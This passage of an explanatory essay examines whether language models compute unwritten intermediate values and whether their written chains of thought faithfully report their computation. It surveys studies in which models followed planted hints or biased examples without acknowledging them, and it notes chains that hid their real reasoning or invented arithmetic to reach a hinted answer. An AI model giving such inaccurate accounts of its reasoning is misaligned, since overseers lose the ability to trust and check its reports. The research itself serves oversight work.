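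A value can pass all these tests without affecting the answer, so the protocol ends with a clamp, which replaces only B's directions with those from another problem. Shalev Merin first removes any overlap with the directions that carry the copied digits, because the clamp could otherwise work by changing the 3 rather than the 5. In one experiment with a short chain, the clamp made Qwen2.5-7B write the other problem's B in 30% of pairs when it included the directions for the copied digits, and in 2% when it didn't. A value counts as used only if clamping it produces the predicted output at least 10 percentage points more often than clamping random directions does.

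### Trying the protocol where the answer is known

To check that the tests could detect a computed value, Shalev Merin tried them on cases where one certainly exists. For example, just before Qwen2.5-7B writes the 5 in "B = 5, A = 6", its hidden state must favour 5.

The first version of the operation swap failed at that token. It compared how accurately probes read the sum and the difference, not how much variation each explained. The hidden state there identified the pair of digits so well that probes could read any function of the pair. They read even functions that Shalev Merin had made up at random with 99% to 100% accuracy. With every score near the maximum, the test could hardly distinguish the sum from the difference.

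Shalev Merin then switched to shares of variation, finalized the new rule, and tested it on cases not used to design it. The rule correctly detected A in Qwen2.5-7B and B in Mistral-7B, each time one token before the model wrote the value. It gave no false positives in 420 new simulations. The Mistral test replaced one on Qwen2.5-1.5B after that model was found to have answered 78% of the problems correctly, below the 80% the plan required. The rule did not change.

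The clamp worked at the first attempt:

| Value that the model uses | Output changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| B, one token before Qwen2.5-7B writes it | 61% |
| B, once written, four tokens before Qwen2.5-7B uses it to write A | 81% |
| The country, in "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" | 79% |

Random directions had no effect in any of these cases. The country is the most useful example, because the model never writes it. The clamp changed the answer when Shalev Merin applied it at the name of the city, but not at the last token of the prompt, although the country was readable there 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on. Replacing the entire hidden state at that token had no effect either, up to layer 20. So a pretrained model can hold a value at a position where it is almost perfectly readable but unused.

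In five small networks trained from scratch, the clamp also detected an unwritten value eight tokens before the answer. The operation swap detected the value at that token too, but it was less specific, because it also detected the value at later tokens where the networks did not use it and gave one false positive in 270 simulations. A positive swap result therefore shows at most that a value is present, not that the network uses it. The swap can also miss a value that is present, since it was already inconclusive three tokens before Qwen wrote B, so a negative result doesn't show that the value is absent.

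### Testing the equations again

With the protocol in place, Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B problems like those at level 3. When the model was about to write a chain, ordinary probes read B 64% of the time and A 32%, somewhat better than in the original study. Qwen had combined the digits of B's equation in a way that copying alone does not explain, but the operation swap was inconclusive.

The chain in the original format begins by repeating the equations, so the model can take the 2 and the 3 from its own text. In a small check of 40 pairs, Shalev Merin replaced the whole hidden state from layer 12 on, either at the end of B's equation in the question or at the last prompt token. Neither replacement ever changed the value Qwen wrote for B.

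In a shorter format ("B = 5, A = 6"), the model has to go back to the question. In this format, replacing the state at the end of B's equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs, and replacing only the directions for the copied digit had the same effect just as often. This suggests that Qwen takes the digits from the question and adds them when it writes B. It might still compute B before the chain begins and not use it, and Shalev Merin concludes that the protocol can't determine whether it does.

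The result was clearer when Qwen answered directly, without writing any steps. It got 69% of the problems right. Ordinary probes at the last prompt token identified B correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model computes a sub-answer while reading the prompt and stores it for later.

If so, something after B's equation should carry it to the answer. Five tokens lie between that equation and the token from which Qwen produces the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the hidden states of all five, at every layer, with states from a second problem that had the same answer but a different B. Here is a pair of this kind:

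| | Problem | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Source of the new states | A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction if the model uses the new B | A = 1 + 4 | 4 | 5 |

Neither problem has the answer 5, so the model could give it only by combining the new B with the old 1. As a control, Shalev Merin replaced the states of the digit that differs between the two versions of B's equation, such as the 2 above. The table shows how often the predicted answer appeared in 1,000 pairs of each kind. Qwen had answered all of these pairs correctly beforehand.

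| States replaced | Pairs that differ in the first digit | Pairs that differ in the second digit |
|---|---|---|
| The five tokens after B's equation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The differing digit's own token | 90% | 88% |

So Qwen does not carry B past its equation as a separate value. It mostly reads the digits from their own tokens in its later layers. Replacing those tokens' states still changed many answers at layer 22 of 28, but almost none at layer 23 or beyond.

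There is slight evidence that the model already represents B at the second digit of B's equation, the first token at which the whole sum is available. When two problems differed only in the first digit and the constant, replacing the second digit's states in one problem with those from the other gave the predicted answer in 6% of pairs. The second digit was the same in both problems, so its states must have contained information about the first digit, and perhaps the sum.

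These results agree with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about sub-answers, but show that the original probes were poor evidence for it. The probes read B 58% of the time at a token whose state Qwen doesn't use for the answer, and 74% of the time at the token where Qwen produces the answer. You can't tell from these two percentages that Qwen uses the second token's state but not the first's.

### An early answer is harder to rule out

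Pairs with the same answer can't show whether the model worked out the answer early, because replacing a 6 with a 6 changes nothing. Shalev Merin repeated the test with pairs that had different answers and the same constant. Replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is too often to be chance but below the 10% that the plan required for a positive result.

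Most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. That token alone gave the other answer in 5% to 6% of pairs. Shalev Merin looked for the source of the effect only after seeing the result. If the "=" counts as part of the output, as it does in Kudo and colleagues' format, even finding the full answer at that token would not show that the model had the answer when it finished reading the question. The effect in these pairs could also come from copies of the digits held in the state.

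The experiments also don't show whether Qwen ever computes B when it answers directly. It could add 2 and 3 and then 1 within the last pass, add all three numbers at once, or look up an answer it has learned for those three digits. Single digits have few enough combinations that memorisation is plausible, so the late use of the digits fits both calculation and Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. The retest also covers only one of the nine models and one of the five levels.

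### An unwritten total in a looped model

Looped models such as Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times, may be the most likely to compute sub-answers without writing them. Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K without written steps was 6.5% after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. These scores are not good evidence that the loops work like written reasoning steps, because most of the gain came from the second loop, which also helps Ouro on tests without arithmetic.

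Shalev Merin looked for such a step in problems like this one: Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer is 47, and the unwritten intermediate value is 60. The analysis covered the last digit of each number, at the point where Ouro has the 4 of 47 and is about to write the 7.

The operation swap gave a positive result there. On problems like Maya's, the sum of the first two numbers explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and their difference explained 0.4%. On problems where the friend took stickers away instead, the difference explained 0.8% and the sum 0.1%. That makes *D₊* 0.2%, *D₋* 0.7% and *I* 0.45%. The required value explained 0.7% on average, and the ratio is about 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.30. The ratio stayed above a recalculated threshold after Shalev Merin allowed for carrying and borrowing.

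But 60 is also 47 + 13. If Ouro had reached 47 in some other way and still had a trace of the 13, its hidden states could show the same pattern. No probe can tell these possibilities apart, because the first total and the answer plus 13 are always the same number.

Evidence of an earlier total would have helped to decide between them. Shalev Merin tested for one at the end of the sentence about the friend, before Ouro reads the 13. The swap there was inconclusive, though it would probably have revealed a total as strong as the later signal. Replacing the states at the end of that sentence also left the answer unchanged, while replacing the states at the second number changed it in 91% of pairs. Like Qwen, Ouro seems to go back to the states at the number itself.

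Shalev Merin also clamped the total during the first three loops, before the answer had fully formed. The last digit changed as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions that carry the answer. The effect is larger than chance but too small to count as use under the protocol, so it remains unclear whether Ouro uses the total at all. Tests on small networks give only partial evidence that clamping would detect such a weakly represented value. Clamping still worked on those networks when Shalev Merin added noise to the data used to find the value's directions, but they represented the value strongly.

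## Whether the written steps report what the model computed

A chain of thought can help a model get more answers right, it can cause the answer, so that changing the steps changes the answer, and it can describe the computation that produced the answer. Kudo and colleagues found that models rely on the text they have just written, and concluded that the chain of thought is faithful. But a model can rely on its text even if the text doesn't describe its computation.

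Suppose a model writes "8 + 6 = 14, carry 1, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6" and then answers that 38 + 26 is 64. It may have computed 64 column by column while reading the question, then answered without using the written steps. The steps would then describe the computation, but they wouldn't cause the answer or help the model reach it. Or the model may take the 4 from the written 14 but get the 6 from a rough estimate of 62 for the total. Changing the 14 to 13 would then change the answer to 63, so the steps cause the answer but describe only half of how the model got it. Dots can also help a model, as they helped DeepSeek V3, even though they don't describe any computation.

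In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues also distinguish a causal chain of thought from a faithful one, which must disclose everything that mattered to the answer. They require the reasoning in a faithful chain to be correct too. That seems too strict, because a model that drops a carry and writes the sum without it has reported its mistake accurately.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

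The best-known tests of faithfulness check whether the chain omits something that influenced the answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts whose examples always had the correct option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The chains gave reasons for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

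Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as someone's opinion or metadata that gave an answer away. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

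Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Measured rates of acknowledgement depend heavily on how researchers count. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Lie to Me*, hints that invite the model to agree with someone were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), they were the most openly acknowledged kind. The written steps can mention a professor's opinion without stating that it decided the answer, and different methods may count such cases differently. In 11.8% of the cases where models had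 followed a misleading hint, the companion paper found no acknowledgement of it anywhere.

A hint can also lead a model to invent arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8, noted that 4/5 is also 0.8, and concluded that the result was 4. But most of these tests check whether a chain omits something. A plain arithmetic problem contains no hint, and a chain that omits a hint may still contain calculations the model used.

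### Cutting the chain short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the written steps cause the answer by cutting them short or inserting mistakes. It used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

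In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

The degree to which the model's answers depended on the chain of thought had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on it more for these questions than for any other set except the algebra problems.

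Lanham and colleagues also gave models of different sizes sums of two to sixteen numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without written steps, and models of every size did so more often on easier sums. The researchers take matching answers as a sign of less faithful reasoning, but a match shows only that the model didn't need the steps. A model that can add 264 and 964 with or without written steps will answer 1,228 both times, whether or not it uses the steps when it writes them.

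### Steps that hardly affect the answer

A newer study examines single steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how probable its original final answer still was. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|*P₁* − *P₂*| + |*P₃* − *P₄*|)

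*P₁* is the probability with the step as written, and *P₂* is the probability with the step altered, both with the earlier steps intact. *P₃* and *P₄* are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. The second pair matters because a model may not need a step if the earlier ones already contain enough information.

The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it shifts the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. These percentages are the source of the often-quoted claim that 30% to 60% of reasoning steps have minimal causal impact.

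The score probably underrates early steps. If a model has to answer a long problem right after its first calculation, it may be unlikely to produce the correct final answer whether or not that calculation is right. The step then scores near zero, even if the next line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher on average.

They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains, and accuracy hardly fell. This is only limited evidence that the model didn't need those steps. A chain that already contains "1 + 5 = 6" can do without "2 + 3 = 5", but the model may have had to write that line to get the 5. A training experiment avoids this problem. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens on new MATH problems instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least some of the steps were unnecessary.

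### Steps from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether steps need to make sense (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group of networks was trained on solutions alone, a second on solutions with the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and a third on solutions with A* steps from a different maze.

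On one type of maze, networks trained on solutions alone found a correct path 10.0% of the time. Networks also trained on the right steps succeeded 79.9% of the time, and those trained on steps from the wrong maze succeeded 83.3% of the time. On cave-like mazes, networks trained on the wrong steps did much better than those trained on the right ones (89.1% against 56.2%). None of the steps written by the networks trained on wrong steps formed a valid search of the maze they were solving.

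The steps therefore helped even though they did not describe a search of the maze. The extra tokens may have given the networks more passes to compute in, as the dots did for Pfau and colleagues' network. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, reports a similar result in question answering, where Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect steps than after training on correct ones.

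Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the steps more valid. In networks trained on correct steps for cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Invalid steps may still be faithful, because they could accurately record a flawed procedure that happened to work.

These experiments show that networks can learn to benefit from irrelevant steps, but not that language models use their written arithmetic this way. When Aravindan and Kejriwal put a wrong calculation into a solution, small models often carried the wrong number through to the answer.

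### Do models add the partial products they write?

The most direct test on arithmetic comes from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B to multiply two-digit numbers and show their work as long multiplication. For 62 × 79, a model should write the partial products 558 (9 × 62) and 4,340 (70 × 62), then add them to get 4,898.

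To find out whether a model adds the numbers it has written, the researchers changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If they changed 558 to 561 and the model's answer rose from 4,898 to 4,901, it had evidently used the altered number. If the answer stayed at 4,898, they inferred that the model had recalled it directly. They tested each partial product separately and counted the model as following its steps if it used the altered number at least once.

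They then trained a probe to predict the outcome from the hidden state just before the sum. This let them estimate, without disturbing the chain, whether a model was about to add its partial products. They did not look for the 558 in the hidden states, so the test doesn't show how the model computed the partial products.

In the written steps, the researchers checked only whether the two partial products added up to the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the two checks agreed. For Qwen3-14B, they used the altered products directly instead of a probe.

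| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written sum adds up, and the model follows its steps | 12.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 42.0 |
| Written sum adds up, but the model doesn't follow its steps | 7.9 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 40.3 |
| Written sum is wrong, but the model follows its steps | 26.2 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Written sum is wrong, and the model doesn't follow its steps | 53.7 | 10.2 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
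| Correct answers | 34.7 | 76.3 | 62.9 | 80.5 |

Hong and colleagues combine the first four rows into a single score, which they call CoT-Interpretability Alignment:

alignment = ½ × [2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*) + 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*)]

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the first four rows in order. The score is 1 if the two checks always agree. For Qwen3-8B, the two fractions are 0.79 and 0.39, which gives 0.59. Llama also scores 0.59, Gemma 0.76 and Qwen3-14B 0.52. If the two checks were unrelated, the three smaller models would still score a little under 0.5, so the 0.59 for Llama and Qwen3-8B is only modestly higher.

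The second row, where the written steps look right but the answer doesn't come from them, best fits the ordinary idea of an unfaithful chain. It covers about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's problems and two-fifths of Qwen3-14B's. The larger model gets more answers right but depends less on its steps, presumably because it can do more of these multiplications without them.

The third row is harder to call unfaithful. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340 correctly but added them to get 4,858. The probe indicated that the model was using these products, so it seems to have slipped in the addition, as a student might. The score counts this as a mismatch between the text and the computation. Such cases account for most of Llama's disagreements.

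A model can fail the test for reasons other than recall. If it adds the altered numbers incorrectly, the researchers count it as not following its steps. Such mistakes may explain many of Llama's cases in the fourth row. A model that corrects the false step 9 × 62 = 561 would also fail, even if it normally uses what it has written.

The researchers checked that the probe wasn't merely detecting correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, it gave higher scores to wrong answers that followed the steps than to right answers that didn't (0.585 against 0.340 on average). The difference was smaller in Gemma (0.595 against 0.496). A second method, based on the model's attention to the partial products, gave the same result as the alteration test on 65% to 78% of problems.

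### Training a model to follow its steps

Hong and colleagues then used the probe to train the models. For each problem, a model wrote 16 solutions. In the simplest method, the researchers kept the solutions on which the two checks agreed, including those with wrong answers, and trained the model on them. In two other methods, they rewarded agreement and correct answers together:

reward = reward for a correct answer + 1 if the two checks agree

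| Model | Alignment before | After the best method | Correct answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.692 | 34.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.678 | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.759 | 0.870 | 62.9% | 78.8% |

A model can make its chain match its computation by changing either what it writes or what it computes. In multiplication, the models mostly changed what they computed. On problems where the two checks had come to agree, altering a partial product changed the output 72.0% of the time after training, compared with 29.0% before. This suggests that the models hadn't simply learned to satisfy the probe. But the researchers had selected those problems because they improved, and the change across all problems was smaller.

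When trained on hints and on two-hop questions, the models instead mostly changed what they reported. Improvements on each of those tasks carried over to the other but not to multiplication, and improvements on multiplication did not carry over to them. A model that learns to use its written partial products evidently does not learn to describe its own computation in general.

The researchers also tested two reasoning models that write long chains, but only on the hint task, not on multiplication. When a hint influenced Qwen3-8B's answer, the model's full output acknowledged the hint more than 90% of the time. But it also discussed the hint in many cases where the probe detected no influence, so its chain tended to say too much about the hint.

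### Do harder problems leave less room?

If a model can't solve a problem in one pass, as may happen when it multiplies 15-digit numbers, it has to write down at least some intermediate results and use them. Consistent with this, Lanham and colleagues found that models relied most on their written steps in algebra, and Qwen3-14B relied less on its steps for multiplications that were easier for it.

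But a model may need extra tokens without needing their content. The maze networks did far better with steps from the wrong maze than with no steps. A chain could also carry information in a form that people can't read, for example in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues tested this by rewording chains. Accuracy stayed about the same, so their model does not seem to have relied on information hidden in the wording.

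Chains for hard problems can also misstate or skip steps. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models made nonsensical leaps on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and still reached the right answer. Barez and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a model miscalculates a hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 later without mentioning the correction. In the maze experiments, the share of correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 87.9% to 51.8% as the mazes became harder than those in training.

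When a calculation is hard, the written steps are less likely to be entirely irrelevant to the answer, but individual lines may still not show how the model computed them. A model can depend on every written partial product and still compute each one with circular representations of numbers and lookup tables that don't appear in the steps.

### Thoughts, explanations or working space

Kambhampati's group objects to calling the steps "thoughts" because the word suggests a reasoning process that researchers haven't shown to exist. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that describing the reasoning step by step would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true if the model had to describe its hidden states completely, but it doesn't seem true of written arithmetic, because models often get the steps of a long calculation right when they can't guess the answer.

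Barez and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a chain is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They argue that a model does many things in parallel, while a text can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. One of their examples is Claude's report that it had carried the 1, though Claude gave it after answering. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models. They would keep the chains, which people find useful for checking and discussing answers, but would test whether the steps affect the answer.

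Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study hidden states by default. Wang compares three explanations of why written steps help: the reasoning happens mainly in the hidden states, it happens mainly in the text, or the gain comes from extra computation in any form. If the text matters most, changing its meaning should have the largest effect on the answer. If computation matters most, other ways of adding the same amount should work just as well. If hidden states matter most, researchers should be able to find results there before the model writes them and change the answer by changing those states.

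Wang finds most support for hidden states but makes an exception for tasks that require explicit intermediate steps, which would include long arithmetic. Even in those tasks, the explanations are hard to separate, because writing "B = 5, A = 6" involves hidden states, text and extra computation at once. Wang also relies on experiments in which researchers improved reasoning by strengthening hidden features. In the experiment by He and colleagues, this made Llama write longer solutions, so the result is only weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

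OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought behind its proof on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Two human experts had rewritten the summary with the help of another model. Bubeck, who thinks models reason as people do, told Quanta Magazine that anyone can read the chain of thought, but outsiders have only the summary. They can use it to check whether the argument is sound and whether people can follow it, but not whether the model reached the proof that way. They can't run tests like those above without the chain itself.

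### How accurately people report their own arithmetic

People's accounts of their arithmetic may be inaccurate too. Thevenot and Barrouillet suspect that practised adults count through small sums without noticing. If so, many people who sincerely report recalling the answer are wrong. But psychologists still dispute this idea, and it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with the models' figures.

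People's written steps can also differ from how they got the answer. A student who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 may still write down 24 and 120 because the teacher wants to see the steps. The student would then have written a correct method without using it. Similarly, in some of Qwen's multiplications, the written sum added up but the answer didn't depend on it. Hong and colleagues altered partial products only for models, so their results don't show whether people follow their written work more closely than models do.
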